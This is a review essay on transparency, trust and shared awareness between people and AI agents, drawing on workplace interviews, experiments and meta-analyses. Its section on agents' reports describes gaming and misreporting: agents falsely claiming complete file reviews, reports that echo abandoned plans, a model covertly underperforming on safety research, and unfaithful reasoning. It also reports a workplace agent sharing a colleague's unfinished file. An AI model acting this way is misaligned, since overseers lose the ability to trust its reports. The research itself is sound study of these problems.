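*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes Team Agent, an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. Each team's copy had an account like an employee's and could work in any chats, documents and bug reports the team gave it access to. People could ask it for help, but it also acted without being asked, reporting bugs it had picked up from conversations, proposing meetings and sending people private messages about their tone.

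In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams for about 45 minutes each. Eleven were software engineers, three were program managers, two were research scientists and one was a product manager. The researchers chose some people who liked the agent and some who didn't. Four had used it for all five months and four for only a week. The researchers then sorted the answers into themes.

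Interviews like these can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but not how common they are. Qadri and colleagues did not measure trust, count how often people followed the agent's suggestions, or vary how much of its workings it showed. The interviewers had no part in building the agent and did not share the raw interviews with its developers, but both groups worked for the same organisation. The staff they interviewed were also unusually keen to experiment with AI.

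### Judging an agent with uneven abilities

Interviewees struggled to judge when to trust the agent. One said it did some things very well and others very badly, a combination rarely found in a person. Another recalled that it had found a fault in a way that probably no human would have tried, but that the same initiative led it to fill documents with mistaken comments.

People often infer one of a colleague's skills from another. An engineer who tracks down a hard bug probably also knows which design document is out of date. Team Agent didn't know this, because it treated every file in a shared folder as equally current. Trust in such an agent needs to be highly specific, in Lee and See's sense, with a separate judgement for each kind of task. A single trust score would hide the differences between tasks.

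People could not see how it worked, either. One interviewee, who called it a "black box", had told it to respond less often. It agreed, but the interviewee did not know where in its memory it had stored the change. Another wanted to know in detail how it worked so they could communicate with it better.

Some people ignored the agent, while one felt obliged to watch its every action, the burden that Miller warned about. Other teams treated it like a new hire and began with low-stakes tasks. Qadri and colleagues recommend this gradual approach, in which a team gives an agent more freedom as it performs well. The approach is sensible, but when abilities are this uneven, success at easy tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will do on harder ones. A team would have to track the agent's performance separately for each kind of work.

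Team Agent sometimes improved the team's shared awareness. For example, one engineer had posted a design document in a chat, where it soon became hard to find. When a technical lead asked the agent for a good design document a month later, it found that one, and the lead approved it.

The agent could also mislead teams. It flagged differences between successive versions of documents as contradictions, and one team's developers lost part of a morning to its comments. One interviewee described a "bystander effect" in which colleagues saw the agent react to a request for help and assumed that someone was dealing with the problem, although the agent wasn't helping at all. Everyone then held the same mistaken belief, which Endsley and Jones consider the most dangerous case.

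### Shared awareness makes people visible too

Most of the earlier experiments were about how much people could see of the machine. But Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, note that teammates need fewer explicit instructions when they can form expectations of one another's actions, knowledge and goals. An agent can form these expectations only if it can see people's work. Team Agent could find the lost document because it had access to the chat, but this access also made people feel watched.

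One interviewee said the agent felt like "big brother". Another felt they had to be positive all the time in case the agent complained. Its private messages about tone made this worse, especially when it took a sarcastic joke seriously. Some people moved sensitive discussions, such as hiring, to chats the agent could not see, and one suspected their team was using its main chat less.

The agent could read what colleagues wrote, but they could not see what it had stored or concluded about them. If people respond by moving their discussions to private chats, the agent will have less information about the team and will probably make more mistakes. Colleagues outside those chats also miss the discussions, so an agent meant to improve shared awareness could reduce it among the human team members.

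Technical limits on what the agent can see or share also have drawbacks. To protect privacy, the developers prevented the agent from using its one-to-one conversations in group chats. One interviewee objected that a good program manager acts on what people say in confidence without repeating it, which the agent could no longer do. Without such limits, the agent could share too much. A person would probably have known to ask before sharing a colleague's unfinished poster, but the agent once posted a link to one because the file was in the team's folder. The colleague did not want anyone to see it yet.

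Qadri and colleagues remark that Team Agent collected and stored data much as the company's email and chat systems did. People seem to have minded the agent more because it took part in their conversations. An agent that read just as much but never spoke might bother them less, though it would be no less intrusive. It might be better to show people what the agent has recorded or inferred about them, a form of what Lyons calls robot-of-human transparency. Such transparency had little measurable benefit in the fetcher game and in Lakhmani's experiment, but participants in those studies had nothing private at stake.

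### Showing people a model's evidence, reasoning or confidence

*PaperTrail* (2026) measured both trust and reliance in a controlled experiment. Twenty-six people used a language model to answer questions about research papers, once with a basic interface and once with an interface that showed the evidence for the model's claims. They reported significantly less trust in the model when the interface showed the evidence (p = 0.015, d = 0.44), but neither their reliance on the model (p = 0.313) nor their confidence (p = 0.525) changed significantly.

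People acted less cautiously than one would expect from their trust ratings alone. But the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest change in behaviour. The researchers also suggest that people may have trusted the interface's openness enough to offset their doubts about the model.

Other experiments measure only whether people accept a model's answers, which researchers sometimes call trust. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people decide whether to hire each of 40 fictional candidates. For the first 20, both the participants and the model had ratings of the candidate's education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which counted for more than either of the other two ratings. The researchers told participants that the model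 did not have this rating.

Participants made each decision alone, then again after seeing the model's recommendation. One group saw none of the model's reasoning, while the others watched a brief or an extensive version of it appear word by word.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, without the extra rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the model, with the extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
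| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People who saw reasoning agreed with the model more, even when they knew it lacked the most important fact. The increase of about four points (p < 0.001) is less than one extra agreement per person in 20 decisions. They also gained significantly less from the extra rating, perhaps partly because they were already modestly more accurate before it appeared.

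Operators in the base-defence task also had information that the agent lacked, but the agent's reasons helped them reject bad plans. The results may differ because the reasons could show operators that the agent was working from an outdated priority. People in the hiring task already knew what the model was missing, so its reasoning may mainly have given them an argument for its recommendation.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could not easily check a model's answers. High-school graduates each judged whether eight answers to hard science and mathematics problems were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. Participants also rated their trust, but the main results concern which answers they judged correct.

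| Display | Correct-use rate | Correct-rejection rate (calculated) | Right answers accepted minus wrong ones (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 46% | 6 points |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 46% | 21 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 49% | 15 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 42% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 21 points |

In the table, people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of the wrong ones (54.0% compared with 54.2%). By the measure in the last column, full reasoning worked as well as the two-sided explanation. These results don't support the abstract's claim that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only the two-sided explanation helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

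Only the two-sided explanation noticeably reduced how often people accepted wrong answers, from 54% with the answer alone to 47%. People judged only about 100 wrong answers with each display, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

People's sense of understanding how the model reached its answer was unreliable. They said the full reasoning helped them understand this in 56.5% of cases, compared with 83% for the one-sided argument, even though a different model had written that argument afterwards. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they judged 87% of the answers to be correct, but only 56% of their judgments were right, compared with 67% when they did not find it helpful.

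Showing a model's uncertainty has had mixed results, as it did with conventional aids. In a large experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the model more, apparently without helping them detect errors. When uncertainty was marked at the level of relations, people reported relying on the model more and checked outside sources less, but they did not agree with it more often. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested about 200 people and found that explaining either a model's verdict or its uncertainty did not significantly change how much they said they relied on the model.

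*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance of a model's answers more than the model's stated confidence did. But office workers, unlike the students using the Recommender, seldom learn immediately after each task whether the agent was right.

### The displayed account must be true

An explanation can accurately describe an agent's reasoning even when that reasoning is wrong. The Recommender's charts, for example, showed the miscalculations it had made, so a student could find them. The Army displays accurately described the agent because the experimenters controlled both what it did and what it showed. A language model can instead give sound reasons for an answer it reached in some other way, so someone who checks those reasons learns little about what the model will do next time.

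Many commercial chatbots don't show their full reasoning. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show summaries instead. *Watching AI Think* (2026) adds that the "thinking" on screen increasingly consists of statements of intention, such as aiming to be supportive, and that these statements affect how warm and competent people find the chatbot.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the answer, and they often test this with planted hints. *CRoS* (2026) describes a version in which they take questions that a model answers correctly, add a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. The score is the share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

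*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a test in which researchers inserted hints into models' written reasoning, so that each model processed them as its own text. Across 45,000 samples from three models, the hints reliably changed answers, which shows that the written reasoning affects the result. But when asked about this influence, the models systematically failed to disclose it.

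*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared cases where the same model gave opposite answers to the same question. The model's reasoning steps were still 96% as similar as when its answers matched. GPT-4o, now an old model, was the only one whose reasoning changed significantly with its answer.

Planted hints are artificial, so in *Would this change your answer?* Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in response to ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

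In models that reason in writing, researchers found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible reasoning, which was unfaithful in some cases. Unfaithful reasoning therefore also occurs without planted hints, though these examples don't show how common it is. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not help predict how edits to a prompt would change its behaviour, so they cannot yet replace a truthful explanation.

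Trust ratings may not reveal that an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one response at a time found responses with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

### Whether agents report their own work accurately

Teammates often need to know what an agent did, which is simpler than knowing why it chose an answer. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files and report how they had done it. The researchers then compared each report with the record of what the agent had read. They counted a file as covered if the agent had read even one line unique to it.

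| Outcome | Share of 1,140 runs |
|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 13.3% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 18.7% |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 35.9% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80% were misleading, with rates for individual models ranging from 59% to 96%. On these figures, if a manager receives a report that admits no gaps, the chance that the agent covered every file is 32.1 ÷ (32.1 + 18.7 + 35.9), or about 37%. That is only slightly higher than the 32% she could have assumed before reading the report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file.

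The rates may not apply to other work, because the tasks were all file reviews and another language model classified the reports. But there is no obvious excuse for the agents' behaviour, since the tasks were feasible and all the files fitted within the amount of text each model could process at once.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which software developers used coding agents for their own work. The agents' final reports referred to about one action in eleven. A summary should leave things out, so this isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers also tried to measure how many of the reports' claims were false, but drew no conclusion because their automated check accepted far more claims than a human reader did.

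They also found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled that plan instead of what it had done. This is bad for shared awareness because a developer who has read the plan expects the work to follow it, and the report confirms that expectation when it is wrong.

An agent may also not disclose how well it did its work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed on some safety research without saying so.

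A log of the agent's actions is more dependable than the agent's own report because the surrounding software, not the agent, records it, but people still have to read the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which people found basic logs cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors increased their confidence more than their accuracy.

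## What reviews and meta-analyses find across studies

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether transparency raises trust, and most are too small to settle the question alone. Some reviewers compare the results side by side to look for a pattern. Others do a meta-analysis, converting each result to a common scale and averaging them, with more weight given to the more precise studies.

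### Comparing results side by side

In 2017 Bhaskara reviewed how researchers had made agents transparent and how this affected the people working with them. She found five studies, all from overlapping teams linked to the US Army Research Laboratory. Three measured trust, and she judged their results inconsistent. In the base-defence task, only the display that included uncertainty raised trust above the level for plans alone. People trusted the squad robot more when its display added predictions. In the convoy task, no display reliably raised trust.

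The studies also added different information at the level Bhaskara calls high transparency. The base-defence study added the agent's uncertainty, the squad robot study added the robot's predicted outcomes, and the RoboLeader study added the age of a report. An average of the three results would not describe the effect of adding any one of these.

A second review, *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models* (Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, 2020), examined the experimental evidence for four models of transparency, including SAT and Lyons's. It also had only five experiments to draw on, and found that attempts to validate the models were mostly incomplete or inconclusive. Researchers using the SAT model disagreed about which information belonged at which level.

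Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more widely, for experiments on situation awareness, workload or performance in safety-critical work. They kept 17 of 1,714 search results, mostly studies of non-experts. Nine measured situation awareness. Five of those found an improvement on at least one measure, and four found none.

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they measure situation awareness. In a study of helicopter crews working with unmanned aircraft, awareness improved on SAGAT's factual questions but not on SART's self-ratings.

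The evidence on awareness among people who respond to an agent's proposals is more limited than the review's abstract suggests. Only one of the six studies of such work measured awareness, the helicopter study, and its results conflicted. According to the review, there is too little data to draw a conclusion about awareness in this kind of work.

The review excluded trust, so it provides no evidence on whether transparency builds it. Like other reviews that count results, it has the weakness of counting a small experiment that finds no significant difference as "no effect", even if the data are compatible with a large effect. Van de Merwe and colleagues wanted to compare effect sizes, but some of the studies reported too few statistics.

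### Two attempts to average the effects of transparency

Two groups of researchers reached seemingly opposite conclusions in 2023. Sargent and colleagues reported large benefits of transparency in a meta-analysis of 81 studies. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a thesis co-advised by one of Sargent's co-authors, gives the average effects from that meta-analysis for adding or increasing transparency. These appear to be differences in standard deviations, since some are too large to be correlations.

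| Outcome | Overall | When the automation worked normally | When it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

If trust is normally distributed, a rise of 0.81 means that the average person with the more transparent system trusts it more than about 79% of people trust the less transparent one. The effect is far larger than in most of the experiments on recommended plans and routes. Sargent and colleagues defined transparency broadly, including explaining a system in advance, showing its confidence and giving people its raw data. Some of these may increase trust much more than an extra line of reasoning does.

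In the last column, transparency increased dependence most when the automation failed, which is when people should depend on it least. People also made fewer errors, which is puzzling. The two averages may come from different sets of studies, or "dependence" may cover more than following wrong advice. Correct-use and correct-rejection rates would be easier to interpret.

Rajabiyazdi reached a much less favourable conclusion in her doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto. Her talk on that work, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (2023), describes 46 eligible experiments, of which 38 measured trust, 30 task performance and 12 situation awareness. Her meta-analysis covers performance in only ten of them. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she writes that these ten do not allow her to conclude that transparency improves performance on average. She ends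 the talk with the broader conclusion that there is "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle".

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Rajabiyazdi pooled only performance results, so she has no average effect on trust to compare with the reported rise. She also accepted only randomised trials that fitted one of her planned comparisons. The main one compared a display with one added type of information against the same display without it. These criteria make the comparison cleaner but leave far fewer studies, especially as many did not report the statistics she needed.

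Failing to find an average benefit across ten studies is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose that ten experiments, each with a standard error of 0.3, find an average benefit of 0.4 standard deviations, and that the true benefit varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about −0.02 to 0.82, which just includes zero. With 81 such experiments it would run from 0.27 to 0.53. Only the reviewer with 81 experiments would report a clear benefit, even though the average was the same in both reviews.

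More studies would help a designer much less. In this example, the range of likely effects in a *new* system (the prediction interval) would be about −0.8 to 1.6 with ten studies and −0.6 to 1.4 with 81. Even with 81 studies, a designer could not rule out that the next display would do harm. Rajabiyazdi's claim is about whether the principle generalises, so it depends more on the variation between systems than on the average.

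At the time of the talk, she had not assessed the quality of the studies in her analysis or checked for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish favourable results. She could also say little about where transparency helps, because eight of the ten studies used people of intermediate skill and only one used highly skilled people.

### Meta-analyses of what affects trust

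In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) examined which features of robots, people and surroundings are associated with higher trust. They collected 29 studies from 1996 to 2010, of which 10 had usable correlations and 11 usable comparisons between groups.

| Factor | Average correlation with trust, r (studies) | Average difference in trust, d (studies) |
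|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.26 (10) | 0.71 (11) |
| The robot's performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| The robot's other attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| The people | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |
| The team, task and setting | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |

The overall r of 0.26 is the average correlation between trust and whatever each study measured, such as how often the robot failed, how close it stood or how human it seemed. Squaring it gives 0.07, which means a factor with that correlation accounts for about 7% of the variation in trust. The overall d of 0.71 is the average difference in trust, in standard deviations, between groups whose robots, people or settings differed in some way. If trust is normally distributed in each group, the average person in the more trusting group trusts the robot more than about 76% of the other group do.

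Neither number measures the effect of transparency. Hancock and colleagues do not estimate that effect separately, and their listed search terms include "failure rate", "false alarm" and "situation awareness" but not "transparency".

Performance, which includes reliability and false alarms, had the strongest correlation with trust, at 0.34, so it accounts for about 12% of the variation in trust (0.34 squared). The factors overlap and each study measured only some of them, so their percentages can't be added up as shares of a single total. The figure of 0.71 for performance comes from just two studies and matches the overall figure by coincidence. Nearly all the studies measured trust by asking people once, after they had dealt with the robot, so the results may not apply to what people do or how their trust develops.

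Five years later, some of the same researchers extended the analysis to all kinds of automation. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) reports an average difference of 0.48 from 30 studies and an average correlation of 0.34 from 16. Factors related to the automation itself had a correlation of 0.41 with trust, which accounts for about 17% of the variation. That category includes more than performance, so the rise from 12% does not show that performance had become more important.

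These analyses suggest that designers who want more trust should first make the agent work better. They don't show how much a display adds to trust when the agent's reliability is fixed, which is what transparency experiments test. Short's own two experiments varied both reliability and display. In them, 208 and 163 people decided whether to close a school because of snow. People trusted a forecasting system more when it was right 90% of the time than when it was right 70%, but their trust was high whether or not they could see the raw data behind its forecasts.

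### Newer estimates for explanations

The closest thing to a recent pooled estimate for transparency and trust comes from research on explanations of AI systems. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies published from 2017 to 2024 and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. Atf and Lewis call this moderate in the abstract but weak in the results. It is weak by their own cut-offs and corresponds to about 4% of the variation in trust.

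If half the people received explanations and half did not, a correlation of 0.20 would equal a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. That is half the effect on trust that Sargent and colleagues reported, although the two analyses cover different kinds of systems and studies.

The correlations also vary widely around the average. Given the variation Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in a new study of the same kind would probably fall between 0.01 and 0.37. Explanations might therefore make almost no difference to trust in one system and a substantial difference in another. It is also unclear how comparable the 90 studies are, because Atf and Lewis say that 30 of them measured trust through interviews, observation or other qualitative methods, which do not readily yield a correlation.

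A correlation cannot show that the explanations caused the trust, because someone who likes a system may rate it as both clear and trustworthy. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that study design matters. It used a language model to extract 308,802 findings from 31,741 papers. Among findings about transparency and trust, 94 of the 103 from uncontrolled studies were positive (91%), compared with 8 of the 14 from controlled studies (57%). The other six controlled findings showed no effect.

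If the findings were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. But one paper can contribute several findings, and the language model may have misread some. The count also ignores effect sizes and the number of participants. Still, the gap is a good reason to discount surveys in which people rate both a system's transparency and their trust in it.

### How later papers cite the evidence

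Researchers often leave out detail when they cite these results. Most of the examples below are from Bhaskara and Rajabiyazdi, who were careful to call the overall evidence inconsistent. The last is from *When to Trust the Machine*, a paper on simulating human-AI collaboration.

| Citation | What the cited work found |
|---|---|
| Bhaskara cites Mercado's and Selkowitz's teams for designers revealing an agent's workings "with the aim of improving trust in the system" | Accurate, because this describes an aim and not a result |
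| Rajabiyazdi cites Mercado's team for a positive impact on performance and "trust calibration" | Operators relied on the agent more appropriately; trust rose on one of two subscales, although the agent was no more reliable |
| Rajabiyazdi cites Skraaning and Jamieson for nuclear crews who performed worst but had "calibrated trust" | Jamieson's slides say that trust increased, not that it matched the agent's reliability |
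| Bhaskara cites Hancock's team for transparency as a factor that could improve trust | No separate estimate for transparency |
| *When to Trust the Machine* cites two meta-analyses for transparency as one of the strongest predictors of trust | See below |

Rajabiyazdi cites two results as showing calibrated trust when they showed something else. The first citation, taken literally, implies that Mercado's team compared trust with reliability, which they did not. The nuclear example is more serious, because higher trust alongside poorer monitoring could equally be a sign of overtrust.

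*When to Trust the Machine* claims that the meta-analyses "confirm transparency and perceived performance as the strongest trust predictors". One of the two meta-analyses is a 2021 paper by Hancock and colleagues, so the 2011 figures cannot refute the claim. But other pooled results make the ranking doubtful. The correlation of 0.20 for explanations is well below the 0.34 for robot performance in 2011 and the 0.41 for automation-related factors in 2016. Sargent's figure of 0.81 supports the claim better, but it is an average difference between displays and does not show how transparency ranks against performance.

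These five citations show how a finding about one subscale, or about people's choices, can turn into a general statement about trust within a sentence or two. They are too few to show how common such errors are.

### The missing test of whether awareness carries the effect

The idea that transparency changes trust by improving awareness is a claim about mediation, in which one variable affects another by changing a third. Researchers seldom test such claims. The collection compiled by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues contains 4,380 findings about mediation and 115,689 about direct effects, or about one for every 26. Many transparency experiments don't measure both trust and awareness, which a test of this claim requires. Of Rajabiyazdi's 46 experiments, 38 measured trust and 12 measured awareness, so between 4 and 12 measured both. Researchers probably measure awareness less often because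 it takes more work to test than trust does.

Measuring both is only a start. A basic mediation test estimates two links:

- **a:** how much the more transparent display improves awareness.
- **b:** how much trust changes with awareness among people who have the same display.

The product a × b is the part of the display's effect on trust that passes through awareness. Suppose the display raises awareness by 0.5 standard deviations (a), and each additional standard deviation of awareness is associated with 0.3 more trust (b). The indirect effect is then 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If trust rises by 0.40 in total, the other 0.25 must come from something else, such as the display looking competent.

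Detecting both links takes more people than most of these experiments had. With the numbers above and 60 people split between two displays, both links would be statistically significant only about three times in ten. Reaching the usual target of eight times in ten would take about 140 people. The studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed had between 10 and 176 participants. Experiments in which everyone uses every display can use fewer people.

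The awareness questions would also need to cover the agent itself, such as when it tends to be wrong or which facts it lacks.

The order of measurement matters too, because trust and awareness can affect each other. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, a NASA paper, cites signs from earlier work that people look less at automation they trust more. If the experimenter measures both only at the end, a link between them could run in either direction. Measuring awareness first, and trust again after each mission, would help show which direction it runs.

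If trust is calibrated, the test also needs a separate estimate of b for each level of reliability. If b were +0.3 for a reliable agent and −0.3 for an unreliable one, an analyst who pooled the two would estimate b at zero and wrongly conclude that awareness is unrelated to trust.

Few experiments have varied reliability and transparency together. Short discusses four earlier ones and reports that in two of them, transparency did not change how strongly trust followed reliability. In the third, a coffee-factory simulation, she reports that transparency made trust follow reliability more closely, as calibration requires. She says transparency weakened the link in the fourth, by Gegoff and colleagues, but the gap in trust between that study's good and poor agents was about the same with either display. None of the four experiments shows whether situation awareness was responsible for the results,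 and only the coffee-factory experiment, published in conference proceedings, supports the claim that transparency calibrates trust.
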